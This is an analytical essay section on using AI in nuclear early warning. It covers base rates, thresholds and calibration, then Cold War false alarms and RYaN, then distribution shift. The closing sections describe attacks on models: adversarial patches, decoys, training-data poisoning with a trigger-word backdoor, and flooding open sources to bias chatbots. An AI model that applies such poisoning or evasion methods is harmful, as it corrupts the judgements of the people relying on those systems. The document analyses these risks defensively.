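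Agencies might instead ask a second AI model to check the first one's result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models to test how different they are. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. The 60 and 87 percent figures measure how often wrong answers match, not how often a second model errs when the first has, so they cannot be used directly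 in the table.

Image models may share fewer failures. *FailBench* (2026) compares vision models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. The average pair scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 (the two models never fail on the same case) to 1 (they fail on exactly the same cases). But combining the best three models raised the performance score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

A model's review of its own work can be nearly useless. When vision models in *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) edited their own lists of objects on a computer screen, they confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1, as in the bottom row of the table. Self-review helped two of the three models on another set of images, and a different model shared only part of the error. An agency can measure how much two systems' errors overlap before relying on the second. *Reliability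 Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) measures overlap by calculating the share of results on each image that every detector gets wrong, then averaging those shares over a test set.

### How more data multiplies coincidences

More data helps if each new source can distinguish preparations for an attack from routine activity. But it also gives software that looks for any unusual combination of observations more chances to find one by coincidence.

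Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the example of a system that checks a million innocent people against 1,000 indicators. Each person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching any given indicator. The chance that someone matches 15 specific indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000. The average person matches five by chance, and about 226 of the million will match 15 or more and be flagged.

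If the operators doubled the number of indicators to 2,000 and still flagged people at 15 matches, the same calculation gives about 83,000 false alerts. They could get back to about 300 by raising the requirement to 23 matches, but then they would miss any real suspect who matched only 20.

The same reasoning applies to garrisons, with fuel deliveries, radio bursts and cancelled leave as indicators. Pollanen assumes in his figures that the matches are unrelated, and he argues that correlation makes the problem worse. A flood at a garrison could set off dozens of indicators at once. Analysts can protect themselves by writing down beforehand which combination of indicators would count as a warning, because a pattern found by searching through thousands of possibilities is much weaker evidence than the same pattern predicted in advance.

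### Choosing a threshold

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. The table below shows the size of this tradeoff for a hypothetical system. The system's scores for harmless weeks and for weeks of attack preparations follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 99 percent sensitivity and 1 percent false-positive rate used above. The base rate is again 1 in 10,000.

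| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Precision | Average time between false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 99.96 percent | 0.1 percent | 10 weeks |
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 1 percent | 2 years |
| 0.1 percent | 94 percent | 9 percent | 19 years |
| 0.01 percent | 82 percent | 45 percent | 190 years |
| 0.001 percent | 65 percent | 87 percent | 1,900 years |

At the strictest setting, most alerts are correct, but the system misses about a third of real preparations. A real system would probably do worse, because under bell curves almost no harmless weeks have extreme scores, while at real garrisons floods, parades and snap inspections can produce them.

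These figures also cover only one site. If the software watched 100 garrisons separately at a 1 percent false-positive rate, staff would receive an average of one false alert a week.

Developers often summarise performance across all thresholds in a single number, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against false-positive rate. This number measures how well a system ranks cases but, as Pollanen points out, not how often its alerts are correct. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1 percent of images were AI-generated, 57 percent of one detector's alerts would be correct. For a combination of several detectors, which had a false-positive rate more than nine times as high, the figure would be 13 percent. An agency that chose between them using a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images could easily pick the wrong one. *HALLMARK*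 (2026), on software that finds faulty citations, reports that if 2 percent of citations were faulty, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false.

### Measuring calibration

To check whether a system's stated probabilities are calibrated, testers sort past predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent. For each bin they compare the average stated probability with how often the event happened. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

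$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert f_b-p_b\rvert$$

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, f_b is the share of those predictions for which the event happened, p_b is their average stated probability, and N is the total number of predictions. The result can depend on the choice of bins, so it is good practice to try several. *Fusion Under Component Failure* varies the number of bins from 5 to 50, and the error of its QUORUM system stays between 0.042 and 0.048.

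For rare events, a low calibration error is little evidence that a system's warnings are reliable. A program that gave a probability of "1 in 10,000" every week would be perfectly calibrated under the assumptions above but would never warn anyone. A system that wrongly gave a 90 percent chance of attack in ten weeks out of 10,000 would add only 0.0009 to its calibration error. Testers therefore need to examine the highest scores separately, although there are far too few historical cases to confirm a low error rate among them.

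When a model's probabilities are wrong, developers can rescale them to match the observed frequencies. Pollanen proves that rescaling leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged if it keeps the cases in the same order. Such a correction therefore doesn't make the system better at telling an exercise from an attack, but it is still worth making, since a leader should see "1 percent" and not "90 percent" on an alert that is right one time in a hundred.

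### When a probability is high enough to act on

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a rule for turning a probability into a decision. Let C_false be the harm done by acting when no attack is coming. Let C_miss be the harm that acting would have prevented when one is. If the probability of an attack is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

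$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

It can make sense to act on a warning that is quite unlikely to be right if the action itself does little harm. Suppose that failing to point a satellite at a garrison when the warning is right would do 1,000 times as much harm as pointing it there for nothing. Pointing the satellite is then justified if the warning has more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being right, so a 1 percent chance is more than enough. Moving bombers away from their bases requires a more probable warning, because a rival may see the movement and take it for preparation to attack.

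C_false is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. C_miss is harder to define. Launching does not stop incoming warheads, so C_miss covers only the loss of the missiles in their silos and the consequences of a weaker retaliation. If C_false is 10,000 times as large as C_miss, the threshold for launching is a 99.99 percent probability of a real attack. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, even four independent alerts, each with a likelihood ratio of 99, would fall just short of that threshold.

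But there is no agreed way to set the 10,000. A planner who thinks the two errors are equally bad gets a threshold of 50 percent, and one who thinks both are infinitely bad gets no threshold, because infinity divided by infinity is undefined. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) notes that even for terrorism, reasonable people disagree about how bad one error is relative to the other. The rule also needs an accurate p. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, recommends applying the threshold directly only if the model is calibrated and its data are representative and plentiful. Data on nuclear attacks are neither, so no test could distinguish a p of 99.9 percent from one of 99.99 percent. And p may change once a leader acts, because the rival will react.

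The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an analyst who can issue an alert or wait for more signals, and who must weigh the value of better information against the time leaders need to respond. The paper applies the model to the attack on Pearl Harbor, where the Japanese fleet's radio silence was itself informative but American analysts misread it. The model assumes that the analyst and the leader agree on how bad each outcome would be. Waiting is often the best choice when days remain, but it is much less useful to a president who has ten minutes.

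### Whether context, ranking and human triage solve the problem

The main reply to the base-rate argument comes from a dispute about counterterrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon funded research into searching huge databases for signs of terrorist plots. Critics calculated that the searches would produce millions of false accusations. Jonas and Harper argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that agencies should instead get better at finding information about specific suspects.

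A classifier with 99.9 percent accuracy, applied once to 300 million people including 3,000 terrorists, would flag 2,997 of the terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, accepted this arithmetic but told the Senate that nobody would build a system that worked this way. He said a real system would screen in stages, collect more data only on people still under suspicion, and follow links from confirmed cases to find terrorists it had missed.

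Jensen and colleagues simulated part of this idea. They created 1,000 groups of five people, made 2 percent of the groups hostile, and gave every person a noisy suspicion score. A second pass averaged each person's score with those of the people linked to them. Innocent people who scored high by chance mostly had low-scoring contacts, so averaging lowered their scores. The second pass performed better than the first at every threshold.

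For finding launchers, this reply is largely right. If analysts open each of the 1,010 alerts from the million images, and accept 95 percent of the real launchers and 2 percent of the false alarms, about 30 alerts remain, a third of them correct. At a minute per image, their review takes 17 hours of work. If a different kind of satellite then images those 30 places, with 95 percent sensitivity, a 1 percent false-positive rate and errors unrelated to those in the earlier steps, about nine real launchers and almost no false alarms remain. The method works because a launcher is either there or not, and someone can look again, provided it has not moved in the meantime.

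A second check works less well for judging whether the launchers have left to attack. Another satellite pass would show the same launchers on the same road. An analyst who mistakes an exercise for attack preparations may do so for the same reasons as the software, and then the review adds almost nothing. Pollanen's formula applies to human judgement as much as to machines, so the reviewer's judgement needs a likelihood ratio too.

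The simulation's result holds only if the targets are linked to one another, the errors of the first pass are unrelated to those links, and the targets cannot hide the links. Missile brigades meet the first condition, since their launchers move together. They probably fail the second, because an exercise also moves a whole brigade. Jensen and colleagues warn that this kind of error can produce whole clusters of false high scores. Whether brigades meet the third condition depends on how well they conceal their movements and communications.

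Ranking the alerts helps staff decide what to read first. But if they have time for only 100 of the 1,010 alerts, they will miss a real launcher ranked 400th because of the false alarms above it. Staff who try to read everything may stop paying attention, a danger that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also describes.

Context can improve an alert in two ways. Analysts can use a calendar of known exercises to discount predictable false alarms, which lowers the false-positive rate but would also hide an attack that began under cover of an exercise. They can also raise the prior probability of an attack when political tension is high, provided they learned of the tension from other evidence. If they inferred it from last week's launcher sightings, they are counting those sightings twice.

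Taipale's defence was conditional on agencies using such alerts only as a reason to investigate further and never letting them trigger serious consequences automatically. An alert with a 1 percent chance of being right is a good reason to redirect a satellite, since it has raised the odds about a hundredfold. But each further stage of checking takes time, and staff could complete several only if the alert came early enough, such as a week before an attack. If missiles were already in the air, the president would have to judge the alert based on whatever checks staff had finished.

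## What past false warnings show

Staff have sometimes had to finish those checks in minutes. Between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems all gave false warnings of attack, and each time someone had to decide whether to believe them. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, also ran a much slower system, called RYaN, from 1981 to 1989. It gathered hundreds of signs that the West might be preparing a nuclear first strike, which makes it the closest precedent for what commanders now want from AI.

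### NORAD's test data, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack, and its computers automatically passed the warning to other command centres. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the data came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and that nobody could explain why the simulated data reached the live display. Newspapers had instead reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

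In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Jimmy Carter. Brown reported that officers at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and NORAD noticed anomalies within about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had seen no launches. Officers could compare these sources because some sensor data also reached them directly, without going through NORAD's computers. In less than six minutes, a threat assessment conference had judged the attack false.

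The National Security Archive's figure of eight minutes appears in a headline according to which NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway". But NORAD's briefers told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very probably false, so the headline may have left out the word "no" by mistake.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that US bomber and missile forces also went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his account is probably more accurate because he wrote it within two weeks of the event and Carter's staff could check the facts.

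NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. It got a $16 million test centre after the alarm, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

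Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the events of 3 June from several conflicting accounts. At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's screen, which had shown no threat until then, now showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 ICBMs that had "already impacted".

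*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, lists three reasons why officers disbelieved the displays: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD gave an all-clear three minutes after the first reading. But 21 minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the matter to a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference closed 32 minutes after the first reading.

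Hart and Goldwater say the late conference was held to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and asks why the officers didn't end the incident much earlier. He argues that they were following checklists, which had no entry for a display that nobody trusted. The events of 6 June support his explanation. NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the error, and it recurred. SAC again sent crews to their aircraft, and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had closed their conference.

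The usual story needs some corrections. GAO lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June, but Odom wrote that day in the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the alarm had stayed below that level. The chip also doesn't fully explain what happened. One display showed six missiles, and another showed 9,000 during a brief earlier incident on 28 May. Podvig notes that a chip inserting twos would not produce either number. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

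The best-known story about these alarms may also belong to June 1980. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning in November 1979 to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. The November screens showed 1,400 missiles. The hour and figures in Gates's account are much closer to those of 3 June, and documents published by the National Security Archive show that Odom listened to that night's conference call. Brzezinski may have remembered the two events as one.

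### A satellite in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

No Soviet or Russian inquiry comparable to the American ones is public, so the next two cases rest largely on participants' recollections.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more. By the usual account, sunlight reflecting off high clouds had resembled the heat of rocket engines. The duty officer, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm within minutes, before radars could have checked the warning. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Podvig cautions that the story is somewhat more complicated. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would have failed against an attacker who opened with a few missiles to destroy command centres.

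On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. Russian radar operators saw a large, fast object that resembled a missile fired from a submarine. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the radar crew had not received the notice. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell from its path that it was not heading for Russia.

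Nothing malfunctioned in this case. The radar correctly detected a rocket, so a second kind of sensor would have confirmed it. The operators lacked a document that another part of their own government held.

### RYaN's indicators

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, presented the RYaN programme at a secret conference in May 1981. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Much of the evidence about the programme comes from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, whose foreign intelligence branch joined it. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents 233 pages of Stasi files.

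The KGB most wanted an agent or document that would reveal a Western decision to attack. It had neither, so it compiled a list of visible signs. By October 1983 the possible signs filled seven binders, and the later catalogue contained 292 indicators covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some were sensible. For example, watchers identified and followed the two aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Other indicators included activity in the White House parking lot, blood bank stocks, and the treatment of important documents at the US National Archives.

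Fischer, a retired CIA officer, suggests that indicators such as the mass slaughter of cattle reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war. He also suspects that the KGB's research institute drew on the German invasion of 1941. If so, its list was fitted to a single past attack of a completely different kind. Jones, of the National Security Archive, is more favourable and finds the full catalogue more rational than the short extracts published earlier.

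Some of the programme's designers understood its limits. In August 1984, Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, discussed them with Stasi officers in Berlin. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records his remark that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off every indicator on the list. He also warned against being misled by the large number of Western military measures, and wanted to keep only the indicators of steps essential to an attack. In the terms of the garrison example, he was worried about both sensitivity and false positives.

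### Scoring and thresholds

Popular accounts describe RYaN as a computer that added up spies' reports and calculated the chance of attack. The documents suggest two separate activities.

One was a computer model that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) described in a secret 1990 report on the Soviet "war scare". According to the board, a special KGB unit managed the program, which measured the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the relative strength of the two sides. It was supposed to warn when the Soviet position had weakened so much that Soviet leaders might consider a pre-emptive attack. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's description of a database of "over 40,000 weighted elements" and its judgement that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on the model during the scare.

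So the model's threshold was a level of Soviet weakness, not a number of suspicious signs. This is an odd basis for warning of an attack, because a country can weaken for years without anyone planning to attack it. It could also be dangerous, because the output bore directly on whether the Soviet Union should strike first.

In the other activity, people watched the 292 indicators. Fischer found no sign in the Stasi's files that either service ranked the indicators, gave them numerical weights or set a number that would count as a warning. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it had covered 226 of them, or 77 percent, "albeit in varying degrees". The figure doesn't show whether those 226 pointed towards war or away from it. The files refer to plans for computer processing, but also to software problems that the two services apparently never solved.

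The organisation behind RYaN was also unfinished. The KGB created the programme's central division only in July 1984, with 50 of the 300 posts set aside for RYaN, and planned to have two people on duty at a time.

### How collectors supplied the alarm

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information about a surprise attack even if they did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more, in what Gordievsky called "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". A telegram of February 1983 gave the London station seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks for collecting information about a surprise attack.

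Slight pressure on collectors can make such a system unreliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the 292 indicators has an independent 5 percent chance of looking suspicious in a normal month, and that headquarters treats 25 or more suspicious indicators as a warning. On average about 15 will look suspicious, and a false warning will occur in about 0.7 percent of months. If collectors know what headquarters wants and resolve a few doubtful cases in its favour, the 5 percent might become 8 percent. The average would then rise to about 23 and false warnings would occur in about 39 percent of months, even though no collector had fabricated anything. More collectors with the same instructions would not help, and neither would a better method of adding up the indicators.

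The KGB did take one precaution. Wolf records that field officers would receive only tasks derived from the list of indicators, not the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to keep them from reporting in stock phrases. But an officer told to check blood banks could still guess what his superiors in Moscow feared.

Some evidence also suggests that the circle was weaker than Gordievsky believed, at least later on. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, said RYaN amounted to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. The surviving monthly summaries, which begin in 1986, are fairly sober. Gordievsky lost access to KGB cables in 1984, so both men may have been right about different years.

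Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, and his officers considered RYaN a waste of time, according to Fischer, but they carried out the KGB's instructions. Jones interprets Shapkin's remarks in Berlin as expressing doubt at a higher level and fear that false warnings could lead the Soviet Union to attack first. The original note supports this less than he suggests. The "clear-headedness" that Jones quotes is a training requirement for the new division's staff, and the note does not mention pre-emption.

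In 1979, officers took minutes to reject a false warning of a missile attack. RYaN, the Soviet program that looked for signs of a planned Western nuclear attack, continued into 1989, when the superpowers were already dismantling missiles. Officers can check a report of incoming missiles against radar, but no single observation could have ruled out a secret Western plan to attack.

### How close Able Archer came to war

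In November 1983, NATO staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe on 8 or 9 November, wrongly reporting an alert at US bases. It said one possible explanation was that the countdown to a first strike had begun.

Anyone who considers the exercise routine has to explain its new features. The National Security Archive lists 170 radio-silent flights that brought 19,000 US soldiers to Europe (Jones gives 16,000), a move to alternate headquarters, new procedures for releasing weapons, and slips of the tongue in which participants called bomber flights nuclear "strikes". Several of these match indicators in the RYaN catalogue. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), PFIAB concluded that the United States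 might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" in 1983.

American analysts had a similar problem interpreting Soviet activity. Soviet air units had stopped flying, and Lt. Gen. Leonard Perroots later wrote that "the absence of flying could always be explained". The pause had lasted a week when photographs from 9 November showed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany, according to *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, an account by the campaign group Nukewatch.

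However, a 1984 US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. Fischer cites what those leaders told each other. In 1981 Andropov said that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, and in May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, thought Washington would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. RYaN was also still incomplete. In a Stasi report dated 7 November 1983, the day the exercise began, a senior KGB official said that Moscow had not yet taken any central decisions on it.

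There is good evidence that some Soviet forces raised their readiness, and fairly good evidence that the KGB spread a false report of an American alert. This evidence does not show that Soviet leaders were close to ordering an attack. Jones found no RYaN report from November 1983, so it is unclear whether the programme's indicators caused any of the military activity.

### What AI might fix and what it would inherit

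| Case | Fault that AI might reduce | Fault that AI would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Slow comparison of the display with each sensor | Simulated data that carry no label |
| June 1980 | The same | A message corrupted after the analysis is finished |
| September 1983 | Confusion between sunlight and a rocket's heat | Glare unlike anything in the training data |
| January 1995 | A launch notice lost in another office | A harmless rocket that really does resemble a missile |
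| RYaN | More reports than staff could sort | Biased collection, and no past nuclear attack from which to learn weights |

The middle column contains real improvements. Software that searched every government message for planned launches might well have found Norway's notice. A program could also have shown SAC within a second that the sensors had detected nothing, although this does not require AI. After June 1980, NORAD simply changed the format of its test message and added a screen showing what it was sending to others. SAC also told its duty officers to compare the two sources first under most conditions.

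AI could also remove some of the clues that exposed these errors. In 1980, officers doubted the warning for three reasons, including that the numbers made no sense and that the command posts disagreed. The first clue was already missing in 1979 because, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* points out, the test data showed a recognisable attack pattern. A model that merges all sources into one assessment and sends it to every command post would remove both clues, because its errors would look plausible and everyone would see the same ones. Officers would then have only the separate sensor data, which they might not look at because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Podvig adds that a call to NORAD might not settle the matter if NORAD's own staff did not know how the model had reached its result.

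Better software would have improved RYaN's analysis of reports but not their collection, which was the bigger problem. A modern model could read every report and learn subtle patterns, but if collectors had slanted the reports, it would learn the slant. An agency could check for slanted collection by asking some officers to look for evidence of peaceful intentions, or by giving others the same task without explaining its purpose.

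### People and separate sensors caught the errors

Officials drew a reassuring conclusion from the American alarms. Brown told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could cascade, because the warning paths were redundant and people could override the computers. Hart and Goldwater found that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, that sending crews to their bombers was a prudent step, and that an attack would have required many further decisions. This argument is strong for June 1980, when the officers had good evidence and used it. But GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

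The fact that none of the four missile alarms led to war is weaker evidence than the record of what officers did. Even if each alarm had carried a 10 percent chance of war, there would have been about a two in three chance that all four ended harmlessly. If one had led to war, there might be nobody left to record it. The count is also incomplete, because NORAD kept no records of false messages from faulty equipment before June 1980. Its spokesmen thought such messages occurred two or three times a year.

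Conditions were also favourable in most of these cases. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American alarms could have had worse results during a serious crisis or a Soviet missile test. Only the September 1983 alarm came at a time of acute tension, and much then depended on one officer.

All these cases were false alarms, so they tested only whether staff could reject a false warning. Officers who dismissed every warning would have the same perfect record. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data.

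## How changed conditions and deliberate deception mislead a model

A faulty chip, stray test data and sunlight on clouds all caused false missile warnings during the Cold War. A model that analyses images can fail without any such fault if the images it receives differ from the ones it learned from. This difference, called distribution shift, can arise by itself, or an opponent can create it on purpose.

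Take the missile garrison again, and suppose developers trained a model to find its launchers using two summers of images from one radar satellite. Several things could then change:

- The brigade receives a new missile whose launcher is longer and has more axles. The model may label it a crane or miss it.
- A replacement satellite uses a different radar frequency, so the same launcher produces a different pattern of bright points.
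- Snow alters the echoes from the ground around the vehicles.
- In wartime the crews hide in forest and leave their support trucks behind, so a model that learned to spot convoys loses its main clue.
- The enemy starts moving launchers every night, and the old average of two outside the garrison no longer describes a normal night.

Snow alters how a launcher looks but not its correct label (covariate shift), so developers can retrain the model on winter images. A new missile type needs a label that the model lacks (semantic shift). A new routine changes what a correct observation means (concept shift). Six launchers on the road may have been alarming last year but may be ordinary now, and more images will not settle whether they are without an analyst's judgement.

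Preparations for nuclear war would probably bring several of these changes at once, and developers have no examples to train a model on. In a Foreign Affairs essay summarised by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Erin Dumbacher argues that an AI warning system would probably have to learn from missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data instead.

### How much accuracy models lose

Shaya (2026) tested networks that identify vehicles in radar images in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*. Most of the images came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple sites, one of sandstone and one of bare soil, and tested them on images from a factory, a city and woodland. Guessing at random among the 40 types would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

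| What the network sees | Accuracy at the training sites | Accuracy at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 percent | 22.8 percent |
| Image with the vehicle blacked out | 75.6 percent | 6.9 percent |
| Vehicle with the background blacked out | 94.7 percent | 30.8 percent |

At the training sites, a network correctly identified vehicles three times out of four even when they were hidden, presumably because it had learned which ground went with which vehicle. At new sites the background misled it, and blacking the background out raised accuracy by eight points. Similarly, a model trained to detect launchers could learn to recognise the garrison's concrete, and would then fail in the forests where launchers disperse. Developers can easily check for this by blacking out the vehicles in their test images. Shaya recommends publishing the result of this check beside any accuracy figure.

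Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 percent accurate at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away.

In Shaya's tests, accuracy was 22.4 percent when no vehicle type had training images near the test angle. When most types had such images and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 percent, and the network labeled most of their images as a better-known type. So a model trained on thousands of pictures of ordinary trucks may well label a new or rarely photographed launcher as a truck.

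Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling launchers from everything else, so these figures do not predict the error rate of a military system. But they are consistent with how Maven's models performed, reportedly succeeding less often in the Philippines than in Afghanistan.

Cloud can also mislead models that analyze optical images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on four sets of overhead pictures. Average accuracy was 84 percent on clean images, 34 percent under medium simulated cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest. The heaviest setting covered the whole image, so a human analyst would have struggled too. But an analyst would have known it, while almost all the models became overconfident. For models trained on satellite and aerial images, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy (the calibration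 error) was 3.4 percentage points on clean images and 40 under medium cloud. The models' calibration ranking on clean images was also almost useless for predicting their ranking under cloud.

Real changes of place, sensor and date seem to reduce a model's performance less than simulated cloud does. Lehmann and colleagues report that models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance on EarthShift, a benchmark built from such real changes. That figure is probably a better guide to routine use than the results from simulated cloud.

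Confusion can be harder to detect in models that answer questions about images in words. *SenseBench* (2026) tested 29 of these models on degraded overhead images. Their performance collapsed when an image had several faults at once, and they often wrote confident descriptions that the image did not support.

### Decoys, disguise and altered inputs

A dummy launcher deceives a model even though no one has altered the data. The satellite works, the file is authentic and the picture accurately shows what is on the ground, so cybersecurity checks will find nothing wrong. Dummies can make a force look larger or draw attention away from the real launchers, while nets and sheds make a force look smaller.

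An altered input differs from a decoy in that the opponent interferes with the data, for example by jamming a sensor, sending false signals or changing pixels in a file. Some changes too small for a person to notice can still change the label a model assigns. Opponents can also print patterns and attach them to real objects.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, compared printed patches with disguise for unmanned attack boats approaching a port. In digital tests, the patches hid a boat from the camera's detection model in up to 29 percent of attempts. None of the 420 configurations made the model label a hostile boat as harmless. A hidden boat still appears on radar, so a simple rule can raise an alarm when radar detects something the camera does not. But a boat disguised as a fishing vessel does not trigger that alarm, because both sensors detect it and the camera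 model labels it harmless.

The RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) found that many attacks designed to hide objects from AI are impractical because the attacker needs to know a lot about the model. Ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. For missile launchers, this suggests that agencies should worry about sheds and dummy launchers before patterns computed to fool a model. However, the study covered only attacks that hide things. An opponent who wants a false warning, or a third country that wants two rivals to fight, would need to make the model detect something that isn't there.

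### Poisoned data and synthetic images

Data poisoning means planting false or altered data in the material a model learns from or consults. An opponent might get images of one launcher type labelled as cranes in a training set, or put false dimensions into a reference list the model uses. INSS, an Israeli research institute, stresses that the user may never see the manipulation, only its effect on a later answer.

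Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to train a language model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger word, regardless of the model's size, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. The experiment shows that a large training set gives less protection than one might expect. It doesn't show that 250 documents could quietly bias a threat assessment, because an analyst would notice gibberish at once.

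Opponents can also flood the open sources that models draw on. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* reports that a Russian network published more than six million coordinated articles in one year, and argues that models treat repetition as a sign of credibility. ExecutiveGov reports that popular chatbots have cited websites linked to Pravda, a pro-Russian network.

There is less evidence from military systems. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the Pentagon is paying for tools that detect fake pictures, video and audio while neglecting poisoned models. The article acknowledges that it is unclear whether the department has encountered such poisoning in its own systems.

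Synthetic images could replace some physical decoys. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes generators that can produce satellite images from real map data, and raises the hypothetical case of a state secretly inserting such images into an opponent's supply. The likelier route is through images bought from companies or collected online, because an agency's own satellites would be difficult to infiltrate.

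Software that detects fake faces is little help here because it looks for cues such as unnatural blinking and skin texture. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) instead looks for signs such as repeated ground textures and abrupt transitions between types of terrain. Better generators will probably leave fewer of these signs.

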